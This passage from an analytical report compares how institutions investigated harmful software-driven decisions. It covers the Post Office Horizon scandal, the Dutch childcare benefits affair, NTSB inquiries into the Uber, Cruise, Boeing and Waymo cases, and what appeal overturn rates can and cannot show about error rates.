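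In 2010 Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, stood trial for stealing about £74,000 and blamed Horizon. Her expert repeatedly asked for Fujitsu's data but received only part of it. The Post Office's lawyers received a report on one Horizon bug three days before the trial, but the defence never saw it. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Post Office cited the verdict in later cases as evidence that Horizon was reliable, even though the court had lacked the relevant records.

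Before Horizon, courts convicted an average of six subpostmasters or staff a year, by Computer Weekly's count. The Solicitors Journal puts the convictions between 2000 and 2015 at more than 700, or over 40 a year. These figures can't show how much of the increase was due to the presumption, because it took effect at almost the same time as Horizon was introduced. Some defendants also pleaded guilty, so no court tested the evidence against them.

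Critics trace the presumption to mistakes by the Law Commission. The barrister Paul Marshall, cited in the Solicitors Journal, says the Commission wrongly believed that most computer errors are visible to the user and come from what the user typed. James Christie, an IT consultant quoted in Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable*, compared the Commission's report with the experts it cited and concluded that the Commission had misunderstood or misrepresented them.

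Restoring section 69 would not solve the problem. Every large program contains bugs and still gets most of its calculations right, so proving that Horizon generally worked would reveal little about one shortfall in one branch. A court would learn more from seeing the developer's records of known faults and finding out whether anyone had looked for those faults in that branch's data.

The government is worried about the practical effects of any reform, because prosecutors use digital evidence in many fraud, sexual offence and driving cases. It has suggested limiting reform to evidence that software generates, such as accounts and automated fraud alerts, and excluding evidence that a device merely records. It puts text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings in the second group, but including breathalyser readings is questionable because a breathalyser also calculates its result.

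The presumption has not been reformed. The ministry consulted on it from January to April 2025 but by September 2026 had not published its promised summary of the responses. Computer Weekly described the rules as unchanged in December 2025. Earlier expert proposals went to the attorney general and to the chair of the committee that writes criminal procedure rules, but the Law Gazette reports that nothing seems to have come of them.

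### How the Post Office reviewed itself

In 2010 a senior finance manager, Rod Ismay, wrote an internal report defending Horizon against its critics. He later told the public inquiry that he had been told to set out the reasons for confidence in the system. He also advised against an independent review, because the Post Office would have to disclose it in court, and any sign that the Post Office doubted Horizon could halt its prosecutions and reopen old ones. Its role as a prosecutor therefore gave it a reason not to investigate its own software.

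Members of Parliament pressed for an outside review, and in 2012 the Post Office hired Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants. In an interim report in July 2013, the firm said it had so far found no system-wide problems with the software. It also described two bugs that had affected 76 branches and criticised how the Post Office investigated shortfalls. In public, the Post Office emphasised the first finding, much as Australian ministers later used the Ombudsman's report on Robodebt.

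Within days, Simon Clarke, a barrister at a law firm that handled the Post Office's prosecutions, gave it far more damaging advice. He wrote that Fujitsu's main expert witness had known about bugs and had not told the courts. The Post Office had a duty to tell the people it had convicted, but their lawyers did not see Clarke's advice until 2020.

Second Sight then examined individual complaints for a mediation scheme. Its investigators became more critical and complained that the Post Office would not give them its full prosecution files. According to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, the Post Office dismissed the firm and ended the scheme in 2015, at about the time its chief lawyer, Jane MacLeod, sent a threatening letter to journalists investigating Horizon.

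A new chairman then asked a senior barrister, Jonathan Swift, to look at the matter again. In 2016 Swift recommended further work, including on whether Fujitsu could change branch records. When subpostmasters sued a few months later, the Post Office, on legal advice, stopped running this work as a separate project and moved it under the litigation, where the Post Office could keep the results confidential by claiming legal privilege.

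Several of these reviewers noticed important parts of the problem, but the Post Office decided what they could see, who read their reports and how long to keep them on. Second Sight was independent in that its staff would criticise the Post Office, which is probably why it lost the contract.

### The High Court case

Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, led 555 claimants in a group action against the Post Office. The action succeeded where individual defendants had failed, largely because the claimants could pay for lawyers and experts, and the court could order the Post Office to produce documents. The claimants' expert obtained Fujitsu's records of known errors and thousands of reports from its support staff.

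Mr Justice Fraser ruled in March 2019 that the Post Office had misread its contracts with subpostmasters. In December he called the Post Office's position on Horizon "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat". He ruled that bugs in the system could cause false shortfalls and had done so many times, and that Fujitsu could alter branch accounts remotely.

Between the two rulings, the Post Office tried to have Fraser removed, alleging bias. He refused to step down, and Sir Peter Coulson, an appeal judge, denied the Post Office permission to appeal. Someone later suggested that Coulson had backed Fraser because they were friends. Rose (2026), in *Coulson persuaded not to speak out over Post Office slur*, reports that Coulson wanted to respond publicly but others talked him out of it.

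The Post Office spent more than £100 million defending the case, according to Computer Weekly. It settled for £58 million, and City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports that most of this went on legal fees. Without outside investors to fund the claim, Fraser would probably never have seen the error records.

His judgments concerned the contracts and the software, so he could not overturn a conviction. The Court of Appeal began quashing convictions in April 2021, starting with 39 that included those of Hamilton and Misra. In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the rest by legislation, which was unprecedented.

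### The public inquiry and the police

Bates at first refused to take part in the government's inquiry because it had no legal powers. According to Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal*, his refusal helped turn the inquiry into a statutory one. Under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry held 226 days of hearings, heard 298 witnesses and disclosed about 274,600 documents.

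Williams could not use these powers to compel MacLeod to testify because she lives in Australia and is not a British national. She gave a written statement but refused to answer questions, even by video. The solicitors' regulator has since brought a disciplinary case against her over that refusal.

Williams published Volume 1 of his report in July 2025. It covers the harm and the compensation, and only briefly discusses who knew what.

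- **Harm.** About 1,000 people faced prosecution, and only 50 to 60 of them escaped conviction. Some 236 went to prison. The lower figure of 700 convictions, common in press reports, broadly covers the Post Office's own prosecutions and leaves out those by other bodies. According to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*, 59 people told the inquiry that they had contemplated suicide, and ten of them had attempted it. Williams saw a "real possibility" that Horizon contributed to 13 suicides.
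- **Knowledge.** Fujitsu employees knew that Horizon had bugs. Several senior people at the Post Office knew, or at least should have known, that the version in use until 2010 could make errors, and some employees knew that its replacement had defects too. The Post Office nevertheless maintained the fiction that the data was accurate.
- **Redress.** About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation. By June 2025 the government had paid out more than £1 billion, but Williams criticised long delays and the "unnecessarily adversarial attitude" of the Post Office and its advisers. Some claimants died before receiving anything.

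Most of his 19 recommendations address these delays and disputes. He asked ministers to define the "full and fair" redress they had promised. He wanted the government to pay for claimants' legal advice, to compensate close relatives who had suffered serious harm, and to stop the Post Office from offering less than its independent panel advised. He also recommended a permanent public body to run such schemes, so that the organisation at fault would not judge claims against itself. The following April, Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, still described the process as slow and adversarial, and blamed the Post Office's approach more than its lawyers.

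The part of the report meant to assign responsibility had not appeared by early December 2026. Williams plans to publish all the remaining volumes together. He is first giving the people he criticises a chance to respond, as inquiry rules require, and the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry says the volumes are also longer and more complex than he expected. Publication is likely in early 2027, according to UA.News' *UK police focus on 15 suspects in Horizon case*, which relays a BBC report.

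The police are also waiting for the inquiry's report. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that at the end of November 2026 they were concentrating on 15 suspects out of more than 50 people of interest, and had interviewed 12 of the 15 under caution. They were still preparing files for prosecutors, who will decide whether to charge anyone. The police had aimed to finish the files by late 2027 or early 2028 but will set a new timetable after reading the report.

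A lack of money is also delaying the criminal investigations. The police warned in May that they had 111 of the 210 investigators they needed, and that the shortage could delay the files by up to five years, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. By November the team had grown to 135, and the government had provided another £8.5 million.

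### The Dutch childcare benefits case

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and checks afterwards whether the parent was entitled to it. From 2013 it used a model to give applications a risk score. The model was trained on past applications that staff had classed as correct or incorrect. Officials then examined the new applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly.

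For more than two years, the score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. Non-citizens can be entitled to the benefit, so not being a Dutch citizen is not in itself evidence of fraud.

The model selected people for checks but did not calculate their debts, and officials identified many of the affected families without it. A separate fraud team investigated childminding agencies and stopped payments to all of a suspect agency's clients. In 2014 it did this to about 300 families who used one agency in Eindhoven.

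A strict recovery rule then turned minor discrepancies into ruinous debts. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves, and the tax authority held that anyone who could not prove paying their full share had no right to any benefit for that year. Suppose Ilse de Wit's childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the benefit covers 90%, or €10,800, and she must pay the other €1,200. If she can prove paying only €1,000, there is evidence for €11,800 of the costs, but under this rule she must repay the entire €10,800.

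| | All-or-nothing rule | Proportional rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Costs that count | €0 | €11,800 |
| Benefit due | €0 | €10,620 |
| Amount to repay | €10,800 | €180 |

Such debts could reach tens of thousands of euros over several years. The tax authority often decided, with little or no individual evidence, that parents had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and then refused them a normal payment plan. Families lost homes and jobs, and some marriages broke down. The government has since recognised about 40,000 parents as victims and promised each at least €30,000.

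### What the parliamentary inquiries found

In November 2020 a committee of the Dutch parliament questioned officials and ministers under oath. Its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), came out that December and found that the treatment of parents had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee, whose chair was the MP Chris van Dam, spread the responsibility widely:

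- **Ministers.** After news reports in 2013 about a Bulgarian gang claiming Dutch benefits, the cabinet took a hard line on fraud and expected the extra checks to pay for themselves. The finance ministry ran the benefit, but the social affairs ministry was responsible for the childcare law, so neither had to deal with the whole problem.
- **The tax authority.** It treated parents as a group and withheld relevant documents from them and from the courts. In 2017 one of its own lawyers, Sandra Palmen, wrote that it had acted reprehensibly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Managers did not follow her advice.
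- **Parliament.** MPs had demanded tough action against fraud and passed laws that left little room for hardship.
- **The courts.** Administrative judges had helped for years to keep the harsh recovery practice going, although the law did not require it.

The Dutch government resigned in January 2021, and prosecutors decided the same month not to open a criminal investigation of the tax authority. Prime minister Mark Rutte also led the next government, which illustrates Thompson's complaint that leaders who take responsibility often suffer little for it.

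A second committee, chaired by the MP Michiel van Nispen, examined three decades of policy on fraud and public services. In *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024), it concluded that government, parliament and the courts had all failed to protect people, and that the same thing could happen again. It also criticised the media's part in the demand for harsher measures.

The second report better explains why so many institutions made similar mistakes, but it is harder to use for accountability. If everyone from journalists to judges contributed, no single body has to answer for the outcome. The 2020 report linked some failures to particular departments and documents. Both committees consisted of MPs reviewing their own institution. They criticised parliament, but other MPs would decide whether to act on the criticism.

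### Judges reviewing their own rulings

The 2020 committee did not question any judges. Politicians who question judges about their rulings can threaten the independence of the courts, so the judiciary reviewed itself.

The district courts published their review in October 2021. They admitted that they had given parents too little protection and apologised. Judges had followed the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, even when they thought the outcome harsh. A few had tried to soften the rule, but most had seen no point in making decisions that the higher court would overturn. Judges had also trusted the tax authority to give them complete files.

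The Council of State's judges reported in November 2021 that they had held on to the all-or-nothing rule for too long, and they too apologised. They had upheld it for most of the 2010s because they gave great weight to consistency and to what they took to be the legislature's intention. In October 2019 they abandoned it and decided that the tax authority could reduce a debt in proportion to the costs a parent had proved. Parliament had not changed the law in the meantime.

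The district courts deferred to the Council of State, which deferred to parliament's supposed wishes and to the tax authority's reading of the law. The tax authority could in turn point to the Council's rulings as proof that it was acting lawfully.

Critics objected that the judges were reviewing their own conduct. Early in 2021 the constitutional scholar Leonard Besselink had argued that the statute did not impose the all-or-nothing rule and that the Council's judges had created it. If he is right, their main error was adopting the rule, and an apology for keeping it too long understates their fault. The 2019 reversal supports his argument, because the judges reached a different result under the same statute.

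The Council's review also left gaps. It covered the Council's rulings but not the advice that another part of the Council had given the government on the benefits legislation before it passed. It explained how the case law had developed, but was less clear about why experienced judges had not reconsidered it after seeing so many similar cases. The review could not reopen cases, so parents who had lost their appeals depended on the government for compensation.

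An outside reviewer would have struggled to answer the second question, because Dutch judges deliberate in secret. Judges reviewing their own court can draw on their memories of those discussions, but outsiders can't check their account. Both reviews did contain admissions against the judges' own interests. But the reviews came after the Council had changed its rulings and a parliamentary committee had publicly blamed the courts, so they are poor evidence that courts would admit such errors unprompted.

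### What inquiries can and cannot establish

Inquiries are good at finding out what particular people knew at a particular time. The Clarke advice and the Palmen memo were both written years before the inquiries began, so the inquiries' hindsight can't have influenced them. Sworn testimony is less reliable, because witnesses have often forgotten events or have reputations to protect, but an inquiry can compare it with such documents. Williams said he would do this with MacLeod's written statement.

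The surviving documents may not be representative. In 2013 Clarke also reported hearing that someone at the Post Office had instructed that minutes of meetings about Horizon be shredded. Careful people may avoid writing things down, which can make them look less involved than colleagues who recorded their doubts.

Hindsight affects how investigators read the documents they have. Palmen's memo now looks decisive, but senior officials receive many warnings, and most do not precede a national scandal. To judge fairly whether officials should have acted on the memo, an investigator would need to know what other warnings they received at the time and how often those were right, which inquiries rarely record.

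Delay makes it harder to establish responsibility. Williams will probably report on it more than 25 years after the first Horizon prosecutions. By then some witnesses will be dead and others will remember little. The original software and many of its managers have long since been replaced.

Inquiries also examine only the worst cases. Managers ignored good legal advice in the Horizon, Dutch and Robodebt cases, but organisations that ignore their lawyers and avoid a scandal don't get an inquiry. Without knowing how many of those there are, nobody can say how dangerous it is to ignore legal advice. For the same reason, three scandals can't show how often automated decisions harm people.

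Inquiries face the same problem when they describe harm, because personal accounts don't show how common it was. Williams's Horizon report included 17 first-hand accounts, which show what the scandal could do to a person but not what happened to a typical claimant among 10,000. In the Dutch case, public anger grew when Statistics Netherlands reported that child protection services had removed more than a thousand children of affected parents from their homes. The agency later compared affected families with similar ones and found no evidence that the benefits affair had raised the rate of such measures. The comparison can't rule out that debt was the deciding factor in some families.

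## Accident investigations of self-driving cars and aircraft software

Accident investigators usually start work within days, and one death can be enough to prompt an investigation. The inquiries into Robodebt, Horizon and the Dutch childcare benefit, by contrast, began years after people were first harmed. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates accidents in aviation, rail, shipping, pipelines and road traffic. It aims to prevent future accidents and leaves fault and liability to the courts.

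### How the NTSB investigates

Congress separated the NTSB from the transport department in 1974 so that it could examine the government's own regulators, according to the aviation magazine Airways. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* describes how an investigation proceeds:

1. Managers decide whether to investigate, usually straight after the accident. If it turns out to be a crime, the police or the FBI take the lead.
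2. Investigators examine the site, collect recordings and maintenance records, and interview witnesses. The NTSB can also hold hearings under oath and compel people to testify.
3. The NTSB admits organisations with useful technical knowledge, such as the manufacturer, as "parties". Their experts work under NTSB investigators.
4. Investigators write factual reports, and the parties check them for accuracy. The reports then go into a public file.
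5. NTSB staff analyse the facts without the parties, who may submit their own proposed findings to the public file.
6. In major cases, the five members debate the staff's draft in public and vote on the probable cause.
7. The NTSB sends safety recommendations to regulators, companies and states. It follows them up but cannot order anyone to adopt them.

The agency tries to finish within 12 to 24 months.

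The NTSB's party system lets a company help investigate its own accident. The NTSB tells parties that their role is a privilege that confers no rights, and defends the system by saying that parties have knowledge its staff lack. The system excludes anyone in a legal role, according to NTSB's *The Party System*, as well as insurers and people who are suing, according to slides published by the National Academies. The NTSB keeps the parties out of the analysis, which limits their influence, but they still supply many of the facts that its staff analyse.

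People without technical expertise to offer are at a disadvantage in accident investigations. AOPA, an American pilots' association, points out that manufacturers routinely take part while pilots and their families rarely do, so families may see little evidence until the investigation is over. *Safety in the Skies*, a report by the research organisation RAND, recommended strengthening the party process, which lets outside organisations take part in investigations.

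### Why damages suits cannot use its conclusions

Federal law (published on GovInfo) forbids using any part of an NTSB accident report in a civil suit for damages over that accident. The law firm CSH Law says courts admit at most the factual portions. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a helicopter case in which the judge struck both the report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it.

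The usual argument for keeping the NTSB's probable-cause findings out of lawsuits is that it makes companies more candid. If a finding could decide a lawsuit worth millions, a manufacturer would have reason to withhold data and dispute the report's wording. The rule also keeps the NTSB from serving as an expert witness for one side.

Injured people bear much of the rule's burden, because they must pay experts to prove again what a public agency has already established. In *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (1991), the plaintiffs wanted to use the NTSB's report, while the engine maker General Electric and the airline United asked the court to exclude it. It is hard to say whether the extra candour justifies this burden, because the NTSB has conducted no comparable investigations without the rule.

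The ban applies only to civil suits for damages, so it offers no protection to an operator who faces criminal charges.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software was approaching at about 44 mph. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat and was supposed to take over if the software failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what happened next from the car's logs.

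| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Mostly switching between a vehicle and an unknown object | None |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, which it soon expected to ride along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
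| 1.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | Recognised an emergency but held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle, directly in the car's path | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | Vasquez took the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her. It had slowed slightly, but only because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

The software detected Herzberg in time but did not recognize that she was crossing the road. Whenever it changed its classification of her, it discarded her previous positions and had to start predicting her path again. It also could not account for the possibility that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect this.

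Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could still avoid the crash within its braking limits, not just to make the impact less severe. Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off when Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

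Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 simulations and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a track with a dummy and found that the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

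Most of the evidence about the software came from Uber. Investigators could check the car's speed and movements against Volvo's factory-installed recorders, but those recorders didn't show how Uber's software had classified Herzberg. Uber's data on the classifications is credible partly because it reflects badly on the company. If the data had cleared Uber, outsiders would have had more reason to want an independent record.

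A camera inside the car showed Vasquez looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. Records from a streaming service showed that her phone was playing a television programme throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its log showed no such activity. Her lawyers later said she had been reading work messages on another phone, according to Newsday (2023). The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to react.

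### Several causes and one conviction

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It then listed contributing factors:

- Uber assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators ineffectively, and did too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works. The NTSB attributed all three failings to the company's inadequate safety culture.
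- Arizona's transport department did not oversee the tests sufficiently.
- Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

Uber had evidence that some of its operators were not paying attention. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rules on phone use, although it rarely reviewed the videos from inside its cars. In autumn 2017 it nevertheless reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. Vasquez had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and investigators found no sign that anyone at Uber had ever reviewed a video of her.

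Prosecutors treated the company and the operator separately. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of another county. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) wrote that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but she did not explain why. She sent the case back, and in September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

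At the hearing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer replied that Uber had put her in the car alone, so a crash was bound to happen eventually. The case partly fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone. Vasquez was the person closest to the failure and the only one convicted, but unlike the operators in some of Elish's examples, she had a real chance to prevent it. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a comment in an Arizona law journal, questions whether anyone in her position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. The NTSB's timings weaken that argument, because she would have had several seconds to respond if she had been watching.

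The way the NTSB words its conclusions may also have directed attention to Vasquez. The agency says it doesn't assign blame, but readers can easily take a "probable cause" followed by "contributing" factors as a ranking of fault. Newsday's report described her lapse as the main cause. RAND had recommended that the NTSB adopt a broader statement of causation, which might have given the decisions of Uber's managers equal prominence.

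The investigation worked better as a way of learning. Uber gave the NTSB detailed data, and the NTSB shared its safety concerns with Uber during the investigation. By December 2018, almost a year before the final report, Uber had removed the one-second delay, stopped its software from discarding an object's history, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and put a second person back in each car. It's unclear whether the ban on using reports in court made Uber cooperate, because the company had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash (Fortune, 2019) and so had less to fear from a damages suit.

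### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco, and the impact threw her in front of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. According to Cruise, its software then mistook the collision for a side impact. The car pulled forward, dragging the woman underneath it for about 20 feet.

A Cruise engineer told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 the next morning. More than 100 employees, including some of those who would brief officials, knew about it before that day's briefings. Cruise planned to show officials a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of the video clearly, and the Cruise staff did not mention the dragging.

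Cruise also had to send a written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety. The form required details of what happened after the crash, but Cruise left out the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day but didn't correct its account in a second report ten days after the accident. Journalists saw only a clip that ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman.

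California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency. It suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October.

Cruise and General Motors then hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what went wrong. Its report, which Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities commission, draws on more than 205,000 documents and on interviews with 88 current or former staff and contractors. The firm blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It also described Cruise as fixated on correcting early news stories that blamed the company for the first collision. But it concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had meant to mislead regulators.

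The lawyers did not interview the regulators because the review was internal. They could not establish which video the Department of Motor Vehicles had seen, so on that question they had to rely mainly on the recollections of Cruise's staff.

In November 2024 Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. According to the Justice Department's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise paid a $500,000 fine and agreed to cooperate with investigators and run a safety compliance programme. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the agreement within three years.

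The admission fits poorly with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion but doesn't strictly contradict it. The firm considered what individual leaders and employees intended, especially in the meetings, while the charge concerned the company's written report. Companies also sometimes accept a charge to avoid a trial. Still, someone who read only the firm's report would have thought the omission was a blunder.

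Quinn Emanuel's investigation was still valuable because it established who knew about the dragging and when. Outsiders would have struggled to do this without access to Cruise's internal messages. The Justice Department gave Cruise credit for a thorough investigation and for publishing the results. The investigation's main weakness was that a firm working for Cruise also judged Cruise's motives, without hearing from the people Cruise had allegedly misled.

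NHTSA had separately fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024, according to *Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report* (2024). Cruise replaced its senior managers, and the employees it identified as responsible left. Prosecutors charged only the company in the San Francisco criminal agreement, whereas in Tempe they cleared the company involved and convicted an employee.

### Boeing's delegated checks

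The NTSB, like the regulators in the Cruise case, becomes involved after an accident. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify an airliner as safe before it carries passengers. The FAA has too few specialists to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve work on its behalf.

Boeing's 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which lowered the nose when a sensor indicated that the plane was pitching up too steeply. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings triggered it repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

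During development, Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful and allowed it to act at lower speeds. The transport department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not given certification documents detailing this change to the FAA. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not.

An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's certification proposals independently. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its employees who acted for the FAA. A committee of the US House of Representatives later accused Boeing of concealing information and the FAA of grossly insufficient oversight. The committee cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who were authorised to act for the FAA reported undue pressure. The NTSB found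 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond correctly to MCAS without testing how they would cope with the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off.

Delegation let the FAA use people who understood the aircraft, but their careers depended on the company they were checking. A law passed in December 2020 kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individuals who act for it at large manufacturers and prohibited companies from interfering with their work.

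### Driverless cars in 2025 and 2026

Several recent investigations concern Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. NHTSA opened one in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus that was unloading children, according to Thubron's *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*. By late January 2026, Waymo's cars had received at least two dozen citations for similar incidents in Austin, Texas. At least four came after a software update meant to fix the problem, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

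*Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (Land Line, 2026) summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings on an Austin incident that shows how a remote operator can contribute to an error. On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. This reverses the situation in Joan Pryce's case, where the case officer had deferred to a machine. If the NTSB names the worker's answer as the probable cause, it will also need to examine what the worker could see and why one wrong answer was enough to send the car past the bus.

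On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a further review, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether Waymo's update had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the update on 17 November 2025. The update therefore didn't solve the problem completely, but it may have helped, since nearly a year had passed since its installation and people may have become more likely to report incidents. To measure its effect, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered before and after the update.

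The same problem affects Waymo's claim that its cars behave better around school buses than human drivers do. Waymo noted that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 violations a year, but that figure means little without knowing how many school buses human drivers and Waymo's cars each encountered.

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before contact, and that a model predicted an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Investigators have video from a school security camera as well as from the car, so they do not depend entirely on Waymo for the sequence of events. The comparison with a human driver is harder to check. It assumes that the human would also have been driving at 17 mph, but a careful driver might have gone more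 slowly past a line of cars outside a school.

### Investigating software that leaves no wreckage

The Austin investigation shows that the NTSB's method can work even when no vehicle has crashed, as in the January incident. Investigators could establish what happened from video and from the exchange between the car and the remote worker. Even in Tempe, investigators learned much more from the software logs than from the damaged Volvo.

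Investigators can also rerun software, which they cannot do with a broken engine. If they had the program that stopped Joan Pryce's benefit, they could apply its matching rule to every claimant and count the false matches. An AI agent may act differently each time, so investigators would need its original transcript and many runs to tell a rare mistake from a common one.

Investigators of automated decisions would first need a way to learn that something has gone wrong, which transport investigators can often take for granted. A plane crash is obvious, but a wrongly stopped benefit may look correct to everyone except the claimant. The deployer would therefore have to report suspicious patterns, such as a jump in successful appeals, before anyone knew the cause.

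The deployer would also have to preserve the exact version of the software, its inputs and its logs, ideally including a copy that the deployer could not alter. People who call for NTSB-style access to AI companies would have to solve this problem too, because those companies hold most of the relevant records.

The number of cases is another obstacle. The NTSB investigates about 1,200 aviation accidents and incidents a year and about 60 in other kinds of transport, which already stretches its staff. The Arnolt Center's *Fly By* reports that in recent years the agency has left the on-scene work to the FAA or others in roughly one in five fatal air crashes. Robodebt alone produced hundreds of thousands of debts, so an investigator would have to treat such a scheme as a single accident and examine a random sample of decisions, leaving individual claims to an ombudsman or a tribunal.

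The ban on using reports in damages suits is harder to justify for benefits software. An airline passenger's family can often find a lawyer because the possible award is large. Joan Pryce could not pay an expert to examine the matching rule just to recover the few weeks' rent she lost. A version of the model for public agencies could keep staff interviews out of court but let claimants use the findings about how the software worked. Staff could then speak freely, and claimants would not each have to prove the same fault.

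## Appeal statistics from internal and external review

Appeal statistics cover thousands or even millions of decisions but contain little detail about each one, unlike an accident investigation, which examines one event in depth. The most commonly quoted figure is the overturn rate, the share of appeals in which a reviewer changes the original decision. Readers can easily mistake it for the share of all decisions that were wrong.

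### The overturn rate and the error rate

Suppose an agency issues 1,000 denials. Claimants appeal 100 of them, and the appeal body overturns 80. If the appeal body is always right, 80 of those denials were wrong and 20 were right. Nobody has reviewed the other 900, so the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 8%, if all 900 were right, to 98%, if all 900 were wrong.

The 80% overturn rate would be a good estimate of the error rate only if the people who appealed had cases about as strong as the people who didn't. People with strong cases have more reason to appeal, which would make 80% too high. But someone who is ill or can't understand the letter may give up on a strong case, and many people with false Robodebt debts never went to the tribunal. Appeals also miss mistakes in the claimant's favour, because people rarely appeal against decisions that benefit them.

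The possible range can be even wider in practice. Select Health's *2025 MEDICARE-H1994 CMS Prior Authorization Metrics* lists 2,461 non-urgent denials by an American insurer, 152 appeals and 147 reversals. The overturn rate was 97%, but the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 6% to 99.8%.

### American health insurance

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. More than half of its members are in Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. Members of these plans usually need the insurer's approval before expensive treatment, and they or their doctors can appeal a denial to the insurer. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, states in *Reconsideration by Part C Independent Review Entity (IRE)* that if the insurer upholds its denial, it must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer.

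KFF, a health policy research organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that these insurers decided 52.8 million requests and denied 4.1 million of them, at least in part. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials. On internal review, the insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of these appealed denials. If the insurers were right on appeal, between 9% and 98% of all denials were at least partly wrong. The range is wide because 88.5% of denials were not appealed.

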